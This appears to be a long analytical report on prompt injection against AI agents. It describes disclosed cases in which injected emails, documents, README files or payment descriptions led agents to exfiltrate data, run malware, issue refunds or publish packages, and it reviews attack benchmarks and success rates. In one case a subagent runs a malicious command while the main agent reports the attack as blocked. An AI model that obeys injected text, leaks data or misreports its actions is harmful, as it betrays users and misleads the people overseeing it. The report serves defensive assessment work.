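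An assessor can test whether an agent resisted an injected task or was unable to do it by giving the agent a harmless version of the task as an ordinary user request. If the agent cannot forward a test file when its own user asks, its failure to follow an injected instruction to forward one is not evidence that it is safe.

### Harm that looks like a permitted action

So far the harmful call has been easy to recognise, because the employee never asked for a message to a stranger. Suppose instead that she asks an assistant with a payment tool to pay a supplier's invoice, and an injection changes the account number. The assistant uses the right tool, pays the right amount and reports that it has paid the invoice, but the money goes to the wrong recipient. A log that records tool names but not their inputs would show nothing unusual.

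In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) built test cases of this sort, in which the injected value has the same type as the expected one, so a check that the field contains a valid account number or web address passes. Agents that work by mouse and keyboard leave an even less informative record, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor. The assessor needs the value that took effect and an independent source for the correct one, such as the supplier's details on file.

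An injection can also add one harmful step to a task that otherwise goes well. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a confirmed attack on an agent that had two approved refunds to issue and a third order to flag as already refunded. The attacker added to a tool's response the claim that the earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, refunded $3,612.59 a second time, and listed the refund in an otherwise complete report. The report was accurate about what the agent had done but presented an unwarranted payment as routine work. Liu and colleagues confirmed 479 multi-step attacks of this kind on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They kept only attacks that worked, so the count doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

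They distinguish three kinds of effect, which may overlap: an action that changes another system or sends information to someone, a change to a resource that lasts after the run, and the delivery of a result to a user or another system. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies harm of the third kind. In its experiments, a provider planted instructions in the description of its own product, and a recommending agent then used what it legitimately knew about the user to argue for that product. Simulated users chose the product more often in all 18 combinations of environment and user model, with average increases of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. Real people may respond differently. The action that takes effect here is the user's own decision, which will not appear in a log of the agent's tool calls.

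### When a vendor accepts a report

A company that receives an injection report has to decide which of these outcomes to treat as flaws. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its severity scale for reported vulnerabilities. Prompt injection comes under "inference manipulation", which covers attacks that manipulate a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. Microsoft treats the scale as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit. According to Cyber Security News, the entry for prompt injection refers to attacks that could steal user data or perform privileged actions, and critical injections that need no user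 action can earn the highest rewards. In terms of the seven stages, Microsoft's rating depends on what the injection could do and whether the victim has to take part.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bug bounty that accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and gets it to perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information in at least 50% of attempts. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The programme also accepts issues that do not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability.

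Such a threshold helps a company identify reports it can reproduce, but it is a poor guide to risk for anyone running the application. An injection that works in 1% of attempts falls far below the 50% threshold, but if an attacker sends it to 10,000 mailboxes and an assistant reads it in each, about 100 attacks will succeed.

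## What disclosed cases show about failed boundaries

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that one email from outside a company could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to give away the company's data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the mail and files they have access to. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack evaded both Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a step that removes links. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the Aim Labs researchers called the attack "zero-click" because it didn't rely on any specific user behaviour.

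Copilot's permission system did not block the attack because it governs what the employee may see, and the employee was entitled to see the data. The researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, argued that an "underprivileged" email should not be able to relate to privileged data. This is close to the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Microsoft learned of the flaw in January 2025 and finished its patch in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

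### Approved destinations that accept data

Many applications try to stop leaks by limiting which sites they can contact. The email application Superhuman did this with a content security policy, a list of sites from which the user's browser may load a page's content. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test in which an unopened email from a stranger contained the injected prompt. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the browser sent the contents of other messages to a Google form that the researchers controlled. The policy allowed this because Superhuman had approved Google's document domain, which also hosts forms that anyone can create. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails this way, and parts of more than 40 in a single response.

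PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday, deployed a first patch on Tuesday, and released further patches until 11 January. Removing Google from the list would not have been enough, because the assistant's web search could open any address, which gave an attacker a second way to send data out. A similar flaw in Grammarly, which belongs to the same company, was less serious because Grammarly's assistant appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, so private data and an outsider's text were rarely in the same context window.

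Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had a stricter barrier. It runs code in a virtual machine that is isolated from the user's computer and could contact only a short list of domains. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release in January 2026, showed that a document uploaded by the user could make the agent send a confidential file to an attacker's Anthropic account without anyone's approval. Anthropic's API was on the list because Cowork needs it, and the document supplied the attacker's API key, the credential that determines which account receives an upload. The main test used Haiku, a small model, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also leaked data in a second scenario. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat application before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged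 it but not fixed it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, had enforced its list of approved domains as written. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as a grant of capabilities, because approving a domain approves every function available there. As a fix, it placed a proxy (a program that inspects and forwards traffic) inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to the API only if the request carries the session's own token. Anthropic's servers could not do this check because they cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. For this one kind of request, the fix provides evidence of whose authority is in use, which Hardy's compiler lacked.

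A case from July 2026 involved the tool that Claude's chat application uses to open web pages. Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user typed or the search tool returned, so the model could not write private data into an address of its own. But the tool also followed links in the pages it had opened. According to Willison, Ayush Paul built a site where the model's choice of links revealed a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. It paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

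All three rules restricted where a request could go, and in each case the attacker found a way to send data out in a permitted request. An assessor should therefore ask of each approved destination whether an outsider can receive data through it. The answer can change when a site adds a feature. Closing one route also does little to close others. After EchoLeak, Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* described further flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, including a preview feature that let data out and an attack that persisted in the assistant's memory. Microsoft has patched those too.

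### Actions that skipped approval

Snowflake, a data-storage company, released a coding agent called Cortex Code in February 2026. The agent asked the user before running most commands, but ran those it classified as safe without asking. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes how a user asked for help with someone else's open-source project, and text in the project's README, its introductory file, got the agent to download and run an outside script. The command checker let the command through because it didn't examine every part of the command.

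The agent also had a sandbox, but the model could request that a command run outside it. The software was supposed to ask the user to approve such requests, but the checker had already classified this command as not needing approval, so it ran outside the sandbox without prompting the user. One mistake in the checker thus disabled two controls that would look independent on an architecture diagram. The script then found credentials that the agent had stored on the computer and used them to copy and delete every table in a Snowflake database.

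The attack worked about half the time. In one run, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent for part of a task) executed the malicious command. The main agent then told the user that it had found a malicious command and advised against running it. An assessor relying on the main agent's report would have wrongly recorded the attack as blocked.

Snowflake received the report on 5 February and released a fix, version 1.0.25, on 28 February. The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reproduced by GCVE (2026), rates it 8.3 out of 10, describes exploitation as "non-deterministic and model-dependent", and listed no known exploitation in April. Snowflake has since arranged for PromptArmor to test selected features before release, starting with work that includes a new sandbox for Cortex Code. The corrected checker closes this gap, but Willison distrusts lists of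 safe command patterns in general and prefers to assume that an agent's command could do anything its process has permission to do.

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, had a more reasonable-looking exemption for messages to the user's own address. Microsoft's documentation, as PromptArmor quotes it, stated that the agent would ask before sending an email or posting a message in Teams, but it sent these messages without asking, and the user had no setting to change this. Images in the messages could leak data. PromptArmor showed in May 2026 that this data could include download links that worked for anyone who had them, so leaking one short link could expose a whole file. The attack entered through a skill file, a set of reusable instructions that the user had uploaded.

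A later flaw in the same product let an attacker send commands into its sandbox and receive the results, including emails and files from connected services. Pressing the stop button did not help. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

Sometimes a check runs too late. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a writing assistant that saved its edits to a document before the user approved them, so data could leave before approval. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports a similar problem in Copilot. Microsoft made the assistant's answers harmless only once they were complete, so an image in an unfinished answer could already have sent its request. Anthropic received outside reports of the same weakness in Claude Code, which read a downloaded project's settings, and could run code from them, before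 asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer first. An assessor who records which control covers a tool call should also record whether the control acts before the call takes effect.

### Storage shared by low and high privileges

Unlike the attacks researchers usually report, the compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached a public release. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated workflow in which Claude sorted issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while reading it.

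The sorting workflow could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it had no access to the credentials for publishing software. GitHub workflows can share a cache, which stores files for reuse between runs, and Cline's nightly release workflow loaded files from the same cache as the sorting workflow. Anyone who controlled the sorting workflow could plant files there for the release workflow to run with its much greater privileges. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares the arrangement to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

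Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026. His report, *Clinejection*, records several further attempts to reach the company, none of which got a substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the JavaScript package registry. It considered the job done because a management page showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen credentials still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

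On 17 February, an unknown party used the token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The package also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version after about eight hours. By then developers had downloaded the package roughly 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity, cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

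The package was certainly published, but the evidence that prompt injection led to it is circumstantial. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, investigated with the help of an AI tool and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January that contained an injection. Its author had apparently copied Khan's tests, which were visible in a public repository. Bargury attributes the theft to the account that posted the issue with high confidence, and thinks its owner was probably hunting for bug bounties. Khan had seen suspicious failures in the release workflow between 31 January and 3 February, but could not confirm how they began. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies its account with "reportedly". If the theft did happen in those days, a stranger could have published a Cline release at any time for at least two weeks, much longer than the eight hours that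 the one they did publish stayed up.

Cline has removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using the cache wherever publishing credentials are present. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and now tests each credential itself to confirm that it no longer works. Most of these changes would make sense even for a company that doesn't use language models.

Documents can connect users as the cache connected workflows. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that hidden text in one Word file could get Microsoft's Copilot to copy that text into a new document and alter the figures there. A colleague who later used the new document would trust its author without knowing that part of it came from a stranger. Word removes colour and font size before passing text to the model, so the model reads text that the user cannot see. Showing users that text might expose this version of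 the attack, but injections can also work when they are visible.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft in March 2026 and went public on 28 July. The attack still worked then, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that it had continued to work after a patch and a change of model. Microsoft has fewer simple fixes available than Anthropic had with its web tool, because copying text from one document into another is most of what the product is for.

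### Harm without a powerful tool, and harm without an injection

Bunq, a Dutch digital bank, had an assistant that answered questions about a customer's account. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, sent a test customer €0.02 with a prompt injection in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a fake request to log in again. The attack needed no tool that moves money. The fake request was more convincing than a phishing email because it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions.

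Bunq had filters for injected text, but this text looked ordinary on its own. The test ended with the phishing message on the screen, so a real victim would still have had to fall for it. Vissers and Van hamme, whose company Blue41 sells security for AI systems, discussed several remedies with Bunq, such as giving the model fewer transaction fields and restricting outbound links. They then confirmed that the bank's mitigations resolved the flaw. The most attractive remedy is to leave out the transaction description when a question doesn't require it, because this doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

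In the June 2026 case, attackers could take over other people's Instagram accounts just by asking Meta's support chatbot, which could complete the whole account recovery process. Willison thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and it doesn't meet the definition used for the other cases. The chatbot did what its user asked, with no hidden instructions and no third party's text misleading it about what the user wanted.

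The system did not check that the person making the request owned the account. An injection filter would have found nothing, and a model that resisted every injection would have made the same mistake. The bot was still a confused deputy, because it used Meta's authority over every account on behalf of someone who had no authority over this one. An assessor therefore also has to check the user's own authority for each tool.

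Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, also failed to check who was making a request. The security company Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could fake a user's click and start one of the assistant's built-in tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, the fake click could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking, it would do so silently.

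In direct prompt injection, a legitimate user can unwittingly submit an attacker's instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. It read like routine instructions for a task but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. Authentication would not have helped, since the employee was who she appeared to be. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work in such a case.

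### The injection cases compared

| Case | Who controlled the input | Boundary crossed | Control that should have stopped it | How far it got | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Anyone who could email an employee | From an outside email to company data | Injection classifier and link removal | Researchers extracted data | Patched the service |
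| Superhuman (January 2026) | Anyone who could email the user | From the mailbox to an outsider's form | List of sites the browser may contact | Researchers extracted emails | Disabled features, then patched them |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | The author of an uploaded document | From the user's folder to another Anthropic account | List of approved domains | Researchers extracted a file | Added a proxy that requires the session's own token |
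| Cline (February 2026) | Anyone with a GitHub account | From sorting issues to publishing software | Separate storage for the two workflows | An unknown attacker published a package | Removed the workflow, the shared cache and long-lived tokens |
| Snowflake Cortex Code (March 2026) | The author of a downloaded project | From project text to commands outside the sandbox | Command checker and user approval | Researchers copied and deleted a database | Fixed the command checker |
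| Bunq (April 2026) | Anyone who could send the customer money | From a payment description to the bank's own messages | Input filters | Researchers displayed a phishing message | Added mitigations that the researchers validated |
| Copilot Cowork (May 2026) | The author of an uploaded skill file | From the user's files to an outside server | Approval before sending | Researchers leaked download links | Mitigated a later sandbox flaw by August |
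| Claude's web tool (July 2026) | The owner of a website | From Claude's memory to that website | Rule on which addresses it may open | A researcher obtained personal details | Stopped it following links in fetched pages |
| Copilot for Word (July 2026) | The author of a source document | From a source document to the user's new one | Separation of source text from the user's request | A researcher altered figures and spread the injection | Issued a patch that the attack survived |

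In most of these cases, the attacker didn't need an account with the victim's organisation or a stolen password, only a place to leave text, such as an inbox, an issue tracker or the description of a two-cent payment. The effective fixes that vendors described in detail mostly changed the software around the model, for example by refusing another account's key or separating a cache. Nine cases are too few to show that such fixes work better than training, but vendors can state exactly what these fixes prevent.

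Repair times varied widely. Superhuman turned off the affected features within three days, while Snowflake's fix took 23 days. Cline left Khan's report unaddressed for 39 days, then removed the workflow within half an hour of publication. A company buying an AI product might learn more by asking who reads the supplier's security reports than by asking which model the product uses.

### What selective disclosure hides

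Researchers choose which products to attack and seldom publish failed attempts, so the table can't show how likely an attack is to succeed against a typical application. Snowflake's 50% is unusual because the researchers reported a rate. Failures occasionally become public. In June 2026, Willison described a challenge in which about 2,000 people made roughly 6,000 attempts to extract secrets by email from one developer's OpenClaw assistant. None succeeded, but if one had, the failures would probably have received little attention.

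Many disclosures also come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. PromptArmor, which found four of the nine cases in the table, is one of them. The affected vendors' own accounts support several of its findings, including those about Cowork and Cortex Code, so these reports should not be dismissed because of commercial interest, though cases that a second party has confirmed deserve more weight. For example, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that an injection leaked full chat histories from xAI's chatbot without the user clicking anything. That August case would deserve more weight if an account from xAI supported it.

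SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) relays a security company's findings about a major retailer without naming it, so the retailer's customers cannot tell whether the flaw affected them. Måløy named Microsoft but withheld the exact text of his injection. Withholding the text protects users while the attack still works, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a patch has stopped it.

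Other reports never reach the people who could act on them. PromptArmor's first report about Notion stalled with HackerOne, which screened reports for Notion. Notion confirmed and fixed the flaw quickly once it learned of it. Such delays become public only when the researcher publishes.

A vendor's statement that nobody has exploited a flaw is the hardest thing to judge. Microsoft said this about EchoLeak and may well be right. But Anthropic warns that when an injection steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, leaving nothing to find afterwards. In the Cline case, the attacker left a package in a public registry, and the company could compare it file by file with the last legitimate release. An attacker who used the same access only to read data would have left no package to examine.

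## Testing how often attacks succeed

A test can yield a success rate, unlike a collection of disclosed cases, because the tester counts every attempt. But the rate depends heavily on how the attacks are written. On one benchmark, a model trained to resist injections followed 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the attacks that a program had revised to get past it.

### Fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark runs the same tasks and the same injected texts on every model. In AgentDojo, each test pairs an ordinary request, such as summarising unread mail for a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an email body. AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can carry out each attacker's goal when its own user asks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks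 in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) count more than 900 such pairs; Debenedetti and Tramèr also helped build AgentDojo.

InjecAgent, another benchmark from 2024, tests agents with tools and groups its attacks by type of harm. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that neither benchmark covers coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and that neither requires the attack to stay hidden from the user.

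Fixed benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, so they suit a developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change to the system prompt made things worse. But developers can train a model on published attacks or similar ones, and it may then score well without resisting new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company dropped two of its own injection tests because recent models had saturated them. A high attack success rate on an old benchmark is still evidence of a vulnerability, but a low rate doesn't show that the model would resist new attacks.

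### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a text, watches how the agent responds and revises the text. Programs can do this at scale, and Hofer and colleagues compared two of them on AgentDojo. GCG uses the target model's internal calculations to choose replacement tokens, so it needs a copy of the model. TAP uses a second language model to write and revise the injection, and needs only the target's responses. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. Against OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5, TAP succeeded in about 5%, and injections tuned on the small models did not transfer to it.

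TAP's results also depended on the model that wrote the injections. Stronger models wrote better ones, and safety-trained models sometimes refused to write any. A low success rate in an automated test may therefore mean that the attacking model was weak or refused the task, so an assessor should ask which attacking model the tester used and how many tries it had.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that reword the prompt, as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For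 the model Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that scan for injected text, three failed against more than 90% of attacks, and the most resistant, PIGuard, failed against 71%.

Keeping the defence's design secret gave limited protection in tests of MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. An attack program got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

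Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded in 69%. However, this compares the combined results of many people with those of a single program.

None of these figures estimates how often a stranger's email would work. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, allowed it plenty of computing power, and gave it the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to evade. They tested whether a determined attacker could get through, and found that one could get past all 12 defences. That is enough to discredit a claim of safety based on a fixed set of attacks. Even a strong adaptive test cannot prove that a defence is sound, because it can only show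 that the tester tried hard to break it and failed.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, according to results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

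The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 37 count towards the rates for individual models. Each began partway through a conversation, with an agent working on a harmless task. The participant controlled one piece of what the agent would read next, such as the body of a marketing email, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In one scenario, the agent was looking for urgent mail, and the participant had to get it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss the deadline.

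In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. Fixed rules checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it revealed the injection. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the fixed rules and two used only the language model.

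The headline rates understate how often agents did harm because they count only harmful actions that also passed the concealment check. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the check in 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are the right ones for an action that nobody can undo, but the lower ones may be fairer if the user could reverse the action after reading about it.

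The choice of denominator matters at least as much. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit only the promising ones for judging. The same successes make up 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. At least one attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 0.5% figure is closer to one participant's chance of succeeding on one attempt, while the 35% figure is closer to the chance of success when many participants keep trying.

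Attacks succeeded most often on agents that call tools through text, at 4.82% of attempts across 18 scenarios. The rate was 3.13% for agents that operate a screen (8 scenarios) and 2.51% for coding agents (15 scenarios). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. Some models didn't follow this pattern. For example, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often when it operated a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%).

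Participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally run alongside their models. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

That description is hard to defend, because the averages include the failures of inexperienced participants, and a better attacker has since succeeded far more often. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained with rewards for successful injections. On a copy of the competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts on either side, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, people had outperformed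 the search program in Nasr and colleagues' tests only nine months earlier. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

Anthropic proposed the Gray Swan competition and advised on its design, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's models ranked best. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort probably doesn't explain the ranking.

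After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. An assessor with little time should therefore start with attacks that have worked on a strong model.

### From one attempt to many

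An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200. A stranger who sent the email assistant one such message a day would have an even chance of succeeding within ten weeks.

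Attempts are often not independent, however. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% by the eighth attempt and practically 100% by the 200th, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

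This is probably because the scenarios differed in difficulty. For example, if one scenario in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the average rate is 10% for a single attempt and still 10% after 50, whereas the formula would give 99.5%. The rate also doesn't rise when an attacker keeps sending the same message to a model that handles it the same way each time.

The formula can also give too low a number. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try, so p rises with each attempt. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successful attacks against each model kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts.

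When an attacker sends the same text to thousands of mailboxes, the expected number of successes is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the mailboxes use the same model, the outcomes are correlated, so most texts fail on every mailbox and an occasional one works on a large share of them.

### Developers' own figures

Developers publish injection results in system cards, their reports on how they tested a new model. The attacks, number of attempts and safeguards differ between cards, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without those details. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the card for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* summarises the one for Claude Opus 5. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Gemini figures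 come from the competition's reruns.

| Model | Test | Attempts and safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
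| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Auto mode switched on | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks saved from the competition | One run of each attack | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Attacks saved from the competition | One run of each attack | 16% |

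Comparisons are most reliable between models tested in the same way. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21% in one generation. A commentary on a later Anthropic system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a further improvement.

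Comparing results between companies is much riskier because the attacks and scenarios were different. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is about 3.1%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5, but this difference doesn't show which model is safer. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra against a GPT-Red-style automated attacker and then tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations, so the 0.21% may be lower than the rate for unfamiliar kinds of attack.

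An assessor also has to find out whether a percentage refers to attempts or scenarios. If the 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, then 200 independent attempts on one scenario would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke after 200 attempts each, then every attack failed in more than 99% of scenarios. A buyer should ask the vendor which one applies.

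The Gemini rates look high compared with the others mainly because every saved attack had already succeeded against at least one model. They still show that Gemini 3 Pro was much harder to mislead than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are older models, so the rates can't be used to judge Google's current models.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest published result for coding agents comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or fraud. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of them. Against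 GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Codex's own automated reviewer and 19.03% succeeded without it.

Claude's result seems to be due mostly to the models themselves. With auto mode off, the average attack success rate against the Claude models was already 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. With so few successful attacks left to prevent, the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

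Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and did not revise them for the models in the test. The test was therefore a fixed benchmark for those models, though a new and private one, and Nasr and colleagues' results show how far success rates can rise once attackers adapt. The comparison with OpenAI is also limited, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a higher reasoning setting than the Claude models and all the models used a browser connection built for the test instead of the companies' own extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer soon after the test.

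A run of failures still puts a ceiling on p, provided the trials are independent. The usual method finds the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n. With 720 independent trials, the 95% upper bound is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same task and injected text, and a model that ignores an injection once will often ignore it again. If all ten runs always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. The right bound lies between the two, and is closer to 4% the more consistently the model responds to each scenario.

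Both bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test, and a real attacker looks for ones the testers left out. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result the day after it was published. Nineteen days after publication, on 26 August 2026, Johann Rehberger described an attack that worked on Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026) cites a success rate of 80%, but Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports three successes in five runs for the main version, and three and four in five for two variants. Three in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even the low end is far above 4%, so the attack must lie outside what the test sampled.

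### Six thousand failures against one assistant

In the public challenge, roughly 2,000 participants tried to extract secrets from an OpenClaw assistant by email. Unlike in the Trajectory Labs test, they could change their approach, but all of their roughly 6,000 attempts failed.

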